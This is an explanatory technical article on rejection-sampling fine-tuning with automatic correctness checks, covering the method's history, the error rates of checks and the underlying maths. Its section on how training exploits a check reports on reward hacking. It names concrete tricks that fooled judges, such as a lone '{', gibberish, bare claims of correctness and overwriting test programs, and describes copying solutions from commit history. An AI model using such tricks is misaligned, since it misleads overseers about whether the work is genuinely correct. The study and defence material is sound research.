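# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with correctness checks, and how it differs from training with a reward model

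## What rejection-sampling fine-tuning does and where it came from

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a way of training a language model on those of its own answers that turn out to be correct. Engineers give the model a set of problems, have it write several answers to each, run every answer through an automatic check, and train the model further on the answers that pass. The method needs few human-written solutions or none, but it does need problems whose answers a program can check, so mathematics and programming are its usual ground. (The same three letters sometimes stand for "reinforcement fine-tuning", a different procedure.)

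RFT is closely related to reinforcement learning and reward models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of outputs with higher rewards. A reward model is a second model trained on human or AI judgments to give any response a numerical score, which can serve as the reward.

### The basic quantities

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For any prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses $y$. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the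 model's adjustable weights. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token.

A real policy spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses to the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", but this example assumes there are only four.

| Response | Probability | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 102 | 0.30 | pass |
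| 20 × 6 = 120, 3 × 6 = 18, difference 102 | 0.10 | pass |
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 92 | 0.40 | fail |
| 17 + 6 = 23 | 0.20 | fail |

The correctness check marks each response as pass or fail, here by comparing the response's last number with 102. The pass rate is the probability that one sampled response passes, in this case 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses passes. Four independent samples all fail with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so pass@4 is about 0.87.

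Two more quantities describe how training changes a policy. Policy entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two responses has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that splits it 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

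$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The value of the KL divergence depends on which policy comes first. If training moves a policy from the even split to the 0.9 to 0.1 split, the divergence is 0.37 with the new policy first and 0.51 with the old policy first. When *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses KL divergence as a penalty, it puts the new policy first, because that order heavily penalizes responses that the original model would almost never have produced.

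The last piece is the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt together with a target response and adjusts the weights so that the target becomes more probable. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the loss for one target of $T$ tokens as

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the model gives the three tokens of a short target the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −log(0.36), about 1.02. The loss would be zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the target or how good it is.

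### The loop on one problem

With the multiplication prompt, one round of RFT runs as follows.

1. The program samples n responses from the policy. With n = 10 it might draw the first response in the table three times, the second once, the third four times and the fourth twice.
2. The check compares each final number with 102. Four responses pass and six fail.
3. The program stores the four passing responses with their prompt and throws the six others away. Many implementations also drop duplicates, which would leave two.
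4. Supervised fine-tuning on the stored responses makes them more probable. Probabilities sum to one, so some other responses must become less probable, although no wrong answer appears anywhere in the training data.
5. The engineers may stop here, or start again at step 1 with the new model, which ought to have a higher pass rate and so to yield more passing responses.

In practice, a round covers thousands of problems. Singh's team sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset. They kept at most ten passing solutions per problem. Without this cap, easy problems would have dominated the training set, since they yield far more passing solutions than hard ones.

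All the samples in a round come from the policy as it stood when the round began. Singh and colleagues call this the main difference from standard reinforcement learning, which keeps drawing fresh samples from the policy as it changes. Training on samples from the current policy is called on-policy, and training on samples from an earlier or different policy is called off-policy. Separating sampling from training keeps RFT's compute needs low and makes it easy to run with large models, because the training step is the one that engineers already use for human-written examples.

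Step 4 doesn't specify which weights to fine-tune. Some of the methods below continue from the latest model, while others return to the original model each round and fine-tune it on the newest data, so that errors and narrow habits from earlier rounds don't build up in the weights.

### The name

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. Suppose someone wants random points spread evenly over a circle but can only sample evenly from a square. They can place the circle inside the square so that it touches all four sides, sample points from the square, and reject those that land outside the circle. About 79% of the points remain, spread evenly over the circle. In general, rejection sampling draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution.

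Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, maps the parts of rejection sampling onto language models: the sampling distribution is the current model, the target is high-quality responses, and a filter decides which responses to accept. His filter is a reward model. The analogy is closer with a correctness check, which accepts a passing response with probability 1 and a failing one with probability 0. The accepted responses are then exact samples from the current model's distribution restricted to passing responses. They are no longer exact samples after duplicates are removed or the number per problem is capped. Keeping only the top-scoring response of a batch, which is also called rejection sampling, doesn't produce exact samples either.

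### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

The loop was in use before it was applied to language models. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The network, which they call the apprentice, played against itself to produce board positions. A much slower tree search, the expert, ran 10,000 simulated games from a position before choosing a move, and a new apprentice learned to imitate the expert. The better apprentice then guided the next search, making the expert stronger. They named the method expert iteration. It had no pass/fail filter; instead, the search improved the training data by replacing the apprentice's moves with better ones. Each round trained the apprentice from scratch, though in an online variant it learned from the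 pooled data of all rounds to date. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning in *STaR*, citing expert iteration as their inspiration. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples. For each question in a dataset, the model wrote one rationale (a chain of reasoning) followed by an answer. They kept the rationales whose answer matched the known one. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

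Problems that the model never solves add nothing to the training set, so this loop stalls on them. For each failed problem, STaR puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asks the model for a rationale that leads to it. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed from the prompt, as though the model had found the reasoning unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, hints raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. The same model reached 60.0% when Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned it to give answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, hints recovered only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy went from 10.1% to 10.7%.

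A model given the answer as a hint can also write a bad argument for it. Singh's team tried hints in preliminary experiments and saw a substantial increase in solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. The later methods draw more samples instead, which Zelikman's team had tried and found worse than hints. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, GPT-J more often reached right answers by wrong reasoning, and training on those solutions hurt its performance.

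Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, named rejection-sampling fine-tuning and used heavy sampling successfully on GSM8K. They first trained models from Meta's LLaMA family on human-written solutions, then sampled up to 100 solutions per question at temperature 0.7. They rejected any solution with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation along the way, and from the rest kept one for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the mixture, in a single round. The training before sampling and the filter, which was stricter than STaR's, may explain the better outcome.

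Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion one. The 33-billion model did not improve, going from 54.6% to 54.5%, even though it produced more correct solutions than the others, 88.7 of every 100. Those solutions contained only 2.78 distinct lists of equations per question, compared with 5.25 for the 7-billion model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of different correct solutions drives the improvement. Pooling samples from several models supports this conclusion, as it raised the 7-billion model's accuracy to 49.3%.

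Two other 2023 methods used a reward model as the filter in this loop, for tasks without a single right answer. In RAFT, Dong and colleagues sampled K responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the current model, rather than the original, on the highest-scoring one. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) sampled translations and kept those that scored above a threshold. They reused each batch of samples for several rounds of fine-tuning while raising the threshold, for instance from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9. Each round continued from the previous model at a lower learning rate, and they kept the original human translations in the training data to stop the model from drifting.

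Singh's team simplified ReST and returned to checking correctness, which meant a matching final answer for mathematics and passing test cases for code. Their version, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting samples and refitting a model to them. It leaves out the human solutions and restarts from the base model in every round, whereas ReST continues from the last model. In a direct comparison, the restarted model did about as well as the continued one on the programming problems used in training, but much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

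Repeating the process helped in mathematics, where Google's PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On the smaller programming set, a second round lowered the test score, probably through overfitting. The team also tested whether the gains came merely from having many solutions per problem. They fine-tuned one model on a single human solution to each of about 5,000 questions, and another on a single solution of the model's own to each. The model's own solutions gave the better result, and the team guesses that this is because they are closer to what the model would write anyway.

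### Its place in current training

By 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable problems had become central to training reasoning models, and RFT was a stage used before or after it. Lambert notes that RFT can follow instruction tuning, reinforcement learning on human preferences, or reinforcement learning on a correctness check.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is the best-documented case. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes four stages of training. First, DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on heavily filtered samples from R1-Zero, an earlier model it had trained by reinforcement learning. Second, it ran large-scale reinforcement learning. Third, it drew a new training set by rejection sampling from the model near the end of the second stage, and used this set for supervised fine-tuning. Fourth, it ran a last round of reinforcement learning that combined correctness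 checks with reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the third-stage set had about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples that passed the filter, and the other 200,000 were for tasks such as writing and translation, partly reused from an older model's training data. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow similar recipes.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), from Tencent, uses the same order to train a model for robots and other agents that act in physical space. The first reinforcement-learning stage uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. The resulting policy then writes four responses to each of a large pool of questions. The team keeps a response only if its final answer passes the check used as the reward during reinforcement learning. A second language model filters out reasoning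 that is incoherent, repetitive or unconnected to the image, and the team favours questions on which the surviving responses agree. About a million examples remain. The team fine-tunes the pre-trained model on these and on examples that give an answer without reasoning, then starts a second reinforcement-learning stage from the fine-tuned model.

They give two reasons for this indirect route. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is an expensive way to produce it in quantity, and continuing to train the resulting policy would carry over its narrow range of outputs. They ran the cycle once and judged that enough.

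In both pipelines, this stage uses the same supervised learning loss that engineers apply to human-written text. But the targets are selected from outputs a model has already produced, and training a model on them changes which outputs it favours.

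## How the correctness check works and where it errs

RFT trains a model on the responses that pass the check, including any with wrong answers. Different checks make different errors because they inspect different parts of a response.

### Kinds of check

For mathematics, the usual check compares final answers. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, used a four-step version to train a 7-billion-parameter model for an Indian university entrance exam.

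1. A program extracts the final answer from the response.
2. The response passes if this answer is identical to the reference answer, or if an algebra program finds the two expressions equal.
3. If neither holds, the response passes if both answers name the same multiple-choice option.
4. If that fails too, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads both answers and decides whether they match.

Step 1 needs a rule for locating the final answer. Many programs take the contents of the last "box", mathematical markup that models put around a final answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points. An answer check tests only the final answer, so it also passes responses that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

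Some answers are measurements, which can only be approximately right. In *EmbodiedMind*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a robotics model to estimate distances and locate objects in images. Their check scores how close a response is to the reference, for example by the distance between the response's point and the reference point, and a threshold on that score determines whether the response passes.

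For code, the check runs unit tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem has two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and passes once the reported fault is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model sees the description of the fault and the code, but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them. Unit tests check behaviour only on the inputs their author chose, and they usually don't check how the code is written.

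In formal proof checking, the policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If the translation into Lean is wrong, a valid proof may solve a different problem or a trivial one. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, including empty statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them. They also describe a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements before proving them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

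The last kind of check uses a language model to judge whether the response's answer is equivalent to the reference. The model can match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", which a fixed rule may fail to do. A generative judge writes out reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative judge gives only the verdict. Neither kind normally evaluates how the response reached its answer.

Judging is much harder without a reference answer. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges of responses to difficult mathematics problems, without giving them reference answers. Half the responses were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Models that answered directly were right 55.1% to 69.1% of the time, and existing models that reasoned at length first were right 73.7% to 78.7% of the time.

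### Selection after the check

Engineers usually apply further rules to the responses that pass the correctness check. For example, Yuan's team removed duplicates, and Singh's team limited the number of solutions per problem.

Other rules depend on how often the policy solves a prompt. Rastogi and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions and sorted the questions by how many of the four were correct.

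| Correct out of four | Questions | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | reinforcement learning only |
| 1 | 9,647 | fine-tuning |
| 2 | 9,066 | fine-tuning |
| 3 | 12,643 | fine-tuning |
| 4 | 67,247 | fine-tuning, 10% sample |

The 10% sample keeps easy questions from dominating the data. Fine-tuning began with the easy questions and moved to harder ones. Wang and colleagues similarly keep all prompts that the model solves only some of the time, and a limited share of those it always solves. They save the prompts it never solves for reinforcement learning.

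When several responses to the same prompt pass the check, a further rule determines which to keep. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that answer questions about weather data by writing and running code over several turns. An attempt qualifies if it receives full credit, uses the required tool and follows the output format. The method keeps at most two qualifying attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, turns and tokens. This favours clean, short work if the check is sound, but it selects empty or meaningless answers first if the check accepts them.

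### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a wrong response that the check accepts, and a false failure is a correct response that it rejects. Their effect on the training data depends on three quantities:

- p, the true success rate, which is the probability that a sampled response is correct;
- t, the probability that a correct response passes;
- f, the probability that a wrong response passes.

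Of all samples, a share pt is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The kept samples consist of these two groups, so the share of them that is truly correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose t = 0.95 and f = 0.02, so the check rejects one correct response in 20 and accepts one wrong response in 50. Out of 1,000 samples, it keeps the following numbers on average.

| True success rate p | Correct and kept | Wrong and kept | Share correct |
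|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.20 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 47.5 | 19 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |

The same check that yields almost clean data on medium prompts yields badly contaminated data on hard ones, because hard prompts produce many wrong responses and few correct ones. Dividing the correct share by the wrong share gives the odds that a kept response is correct:

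$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a response is correct by t/f, which is 47.5 in this example. Even odds become 47.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 2.5 to 1. If fewer than about 2% of the sampled responses are correct, most of the kept responses are wrong.

False failures mainly shrink the training set, while false passes add incorrect responses to it. On the prompts with p = 0.05, doubling f from 2% to 4% would lower the correct share from 71% to 56%. False failures would lower it about as much only if t fell from 95% to 50%.

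Drawing more samples per prompt lets in more false passes from prompts that the policy cannot solve. If the false-pass rate f is 0.02 and errors are independent, four samples produce at least one false pass on 8% of such prompts, and 64 samples do so on 73%. In practice, errors cluster, which would concentrate the false passes on fewer prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of a rule-based check on eight responses to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

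These results suggest that the selection rules above can increase the share of false passes in the training data. Rastogi's team used the solutions to questions that the model solved once in four attempts, but only a tenth of the solutions to questions that it always solved. This gives more weight to hard questions, where a passing solution is most likely to be a false pass.

The formula also treats t and f as fixed, although both can change with the prompt and the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that had no reference answers. It rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest. The share of wrong responses it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the responses became stronger.

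### Measured error rates

Rule-based answer checks err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checks on responses from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgments as the true labels. More than 99% of the accepted responses were correct, but the checks accepted only 86% of the correct responses on average. They accepted 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, and below 60% on general science questions. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models.

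The 99% figure is precision, the same quantity the formula gives, so it depends on how often the tested model was right. If 80% of the responses were correct and t was 0.86, a precision of 99% would still allow an f of 3.5%. A check with excellent precision on a strong model's responses can therefore still accept many wrong answers when a weaker model attempts hard problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule with a language-model judge on 500 competition problems. The rule rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one case, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response with an empty answer box. These counts are out of all 500 items, so they don't give t and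 f directly, but a judge that wrongly accepts a third of all items is of little use as a filter.

*TinyV* (2025) reports that rule-based checks reject correct answers mainly because of differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that the study found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Results also depend heavily on how a check is configured. In another audit they cite, four configurations of common mathematics checks accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers, and one also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. The reference can also be wrong, as it is for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, the programming test mentioned earlier.

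Tests for code can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, many programs that had passed the original tests failed, and pass@k fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of those samples were wrong. Gupta and Joshi, who collected these results, add that tests written by a language model can instead reject correct programs. In one study, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair a faulty set were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

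In 2026, OpenAI audited coding benchmarks whose tests come from real software projects. The company uses these benchmarks to compare models, but similar tests also serve as correctness checks in training. For SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a correct solution with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not ask for. One description asked for a single fix to a mathematical function, while the tests also checked two others.

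OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models often failed them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 16% of all 500, and the remaining 362 may contain more. When a test demands an unstated detail, a model can still pass if it remembers the original code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model used release notes in its reasoning to work out a parameter that the description never required. If such a test were used to filter training data, it would keep solutions that rely on memory and discard equally good ones that lack the unstated detail.

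OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 27.4%, and experienced engineers put it at 34.1%. Most of the categories of broken tasks again concern correct solutions that fail, but the agents judged that 4.1% of the tasks had tests that let incomplete solutions pass, and the engineers judged that 9.4% did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed by copying solutions from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes, instead of solving the task.

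### How training comes to exploit a check

Repeated rounds of training can multiply occasional false passes. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses use a trick that passes the check on any prompt, and that the other 99% are genuine attempts, of which 5% succeed. After filtering, the trick makes up 17% of the kept responses. Suppose also that after each round, the fine-tuned model uses the trick on new prompts as often as it appeared in the kept responses, while its genuine attempts still succeed 5% of the time. The trick then makes up 80% of the kept responses in the second round and 99% in the third. If half the genuine attempts succeeded, it would still make up less than 8% after three rounds.

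Real training should slow this growth by improving the honest attempts. Still, the calculation shows why a trick can spread, because the same trick works on every prompt, while each problem needs its own solution. Restarting from the original model in every round, as Singh's team did, would not remove the trick, because the data would still contain it. This process is called reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and most experiments on it use reinforcement learning rather than RFT.

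Errors that the policy cannot influence are less dangerous. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the effect of random errors in reinforcement learning depends on t − f, the rate at which the check accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Errors mainly slow learning down if this difference is positive, but training favours wrong answers if it is negative. In programming experiments with artificial errors, the change occurred at zero, as predicted. The same threshold applies to RFT, because filtering improves the odds of a correct response only when t exceeds f.

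A model can learn to exploit an error in the check when something reliably triggers it. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a check for arithmetic problems also accepted wrong responses containing the word "python". True accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean check. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become more common in the model's responses. Natural flaws in a check are not always exploited either. In a study of leaky tests on MBPP, training inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed and false passes did not increase over 800 steps.

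Huang's team saw a model learn to exploit a judge that had no deliberately planted flaw. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, checking each answer with a rule and sending those it rejected to the judge. With an ordinary language model as judge, average accuracy reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone. Fine-tuning the judge made it more accurate on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned judge, the reward suddenly rose while the true success rate, as measured by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted both.

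The ordinary judge also accepted many such answers when Huang's team tried them directly, yet the policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) suggest in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it. They define exposure as the rate at which the policy produces a trick multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. To test the idea, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in 36 runs against seven judges and tracked 14 known tricks, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

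The original model almost never used these tricks (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the team first planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples replaced by each trick. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure spread first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that trick in six runs, and how often the model initially used each trick would have identified it in two. In six more runs, the team planted only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the one with the higher exposure again spread first every time.

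Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model solved 17% of the time. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the model solved 76% of the time. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so a trick that passes the check gets a high score when most of the others fail. Such a trick counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Hard prompts therefore risk both adding a higher share of false passes to filtered data and strengthening tricks in later reinforcement learning.

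The study used a small model and planted the tricks, so it doesn't show how often exploitation arises naturally. But its preparation resembles a round of RFT with a check that accepts some wrong answers, since it fine-tuned the model on the model's own correct answers mixed with false passes. Exploitation appeared in all three runs with planted tricks and in none of the three matching control runs without them.

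Gupta and Joshi report another experiment on this sequence, in which models could cheat by overwriting the test program. Researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off. The samples are too small to show that fine-tuning makes cheating more frequent, but fine-tuning may make the outcome worse.

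Yu and colleagues compared RFT, reinforcement learning, and RFT followed by reinforcement learning, but they measured accuracy and not gaming. All three methods improved on the original models. Reinforcement learning alone worked best for the 4-billion-parameter model (57.2%), and the combination worked best for the 27-billion-parameter model (70.8%). They trained each configuration only once, so the best method may have differed between the two sizes by chance.

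### Defences

Checking answers with a rule first and sending only the rejected ones to a judge recovers many false failures, with a moderate increase in training time (25.7% in Huang's experiments). But this doesn't protect against a weak judge, because a meaningless answer fails the rule and goes to the judge. A discriminative judge resisted exploitation much better. When Huang and colleagues trained against one called xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the true success rate throughout. They suggest this is because the judge writes no reasoning, which leaves less text for a trick to steer. Lyu also found no exploitation in runs against a smaller version of xVerify.

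When one trick is blocked, another tends to replace it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to block one trick. In the two runs where they blocked the trick that had originally spread, another took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining the judge on known tricks prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a fresh search found new tricks that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the studies in the survey tested defences against exploitation during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

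Repairing the check or the data addresses the cause more directly. One group sampled 16 programs per task to find tests that accept wrong programs, and removed about half of the false passes by repairing the 18 worst test sets. In the experiment with the overwritten test program, filtering the fine-tuning data by true success instead of the faulty check removed the inherited cheating. Engineers can make this kind of repair fairly easily with RFT, because they have all the kept responses before training begins and can run a second, stricter check on them.

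## How a pass/fail filter expresses a preference

Training only on the responses that pass amounts to ranking every passing response above every failing one. Responses within each group tie, even if one passing response is far clearer than another, or one failing response contains a single slip and another is nonsense.

### The filtered distribution

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produces the samples, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ passes and 0 if it fails. The filtered distribution is the original probability times the pass indicator, divided by the pass rate $Z(x)$:

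$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

Consider an invented prompt with only four possible responses.

| Response | Before filtering | Check | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 0.10 | pass | 0.25 |
| B: correct and muddled | 0.30 | pass | 0.75 |
| C: wrong and fluent | 0.45 | fail | 0 |
| D: wrong and muddled | 0.15 | fail | 0 |

The pass rate is 0.40, so the filter divides the probabilities of A and B by 0.40 and removes C and D. B remains three times as probable as A. Most readers would prefer A, but the check does not distinguish between them, so their relative probability still depends only on the model before filtering.

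Filtering can make the writing worse on average. Before filtering, 55% of the responses are clear or fluent (A and C), and afterwards only 25% are. The check doesn't measure style, but this model writes well mostly when it is wrong, so removing the wrong answers removes most of the good writing.

The filtered distribution also has an exact mathematical description. As Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out, it is the closest to the original policy of all the distributions that always pass. For any distribution $s$ that contains only passing responses,

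$$\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, q) - \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every $s$, and the first is zero only when $s$ equals $q$. In the example, the filtered distribution has a divergence of 0.92 from the original policy, compared with 1.06 for an even split between A and B and 2.30 for a policy that always answers A. Moving the model toward clear answers would therefore require a larger change than only making its answers correct.

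### The link to reward maximization

Training with a reward usually balances two aims, a high average reward and a policy that stays close to the original. A KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ combines them in one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their training method on the known solution to this problem:

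$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\alpha(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $Z_\alpha(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\alpha \log Z_\alpha - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\alpha)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it has its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\alpha$.

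Rejection sampling can draw from this solution without any training. A program samples a response from $\pi_0$ and accepts it with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The chance of drawing a given response and then accepting it is $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$ times a constant, so the accepted responses follow $\pi_\alpha$ exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used an approximate version of this rule for summaries and dialogue. They sampled 64 candidates per prompt from a language model, scored them with a reward model, and selected eight.

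With a correctness check, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The program accepts every passing response and accepts a failing one with probability $\exp(-1/\alpha)$. The four responses show the effect of weakening the penalty.

| Penalty strength α | Chance of accepting a failing response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | almost 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
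| 1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Approaching 0 | approaching 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the filtered distribution. A and B keep their ratio of 1 to 3 in every row because they have the same reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general. Their formula for the remaining error equals the share of failing responses in $\pi_\alpha$:

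$$\frac{e^{-1/\alpha}(1-Z)}{Z + e^{-1/\alpha}(1-Z)}$$

A lower pass rate requires a smaller $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, failing responses make up 1% of the solution when the pass rate is 0.40, but 40% when it is 0.01. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 reduces that 40% to less than 0.5%.

If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, the penalty disappears and any policy that always passes is optimal, including one that always answers A and one that always answers B. A tiny penalty breaks this tie in favour of the policy closest to the original.

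The limit also depends on the reward having only two values. Liu and colleagues note that when scores are finely graded, a penalty approaching zero leaves only the highest-scoring response. With a correctness check, all passing responses remain because they share the top score. Liu and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a measure of trust in the reward and would set it low only when the reward is accurate and robust. On this reading, using a hard filter means trusting the check completely, even on hard prompts, where false passes can outnumber correct answers.

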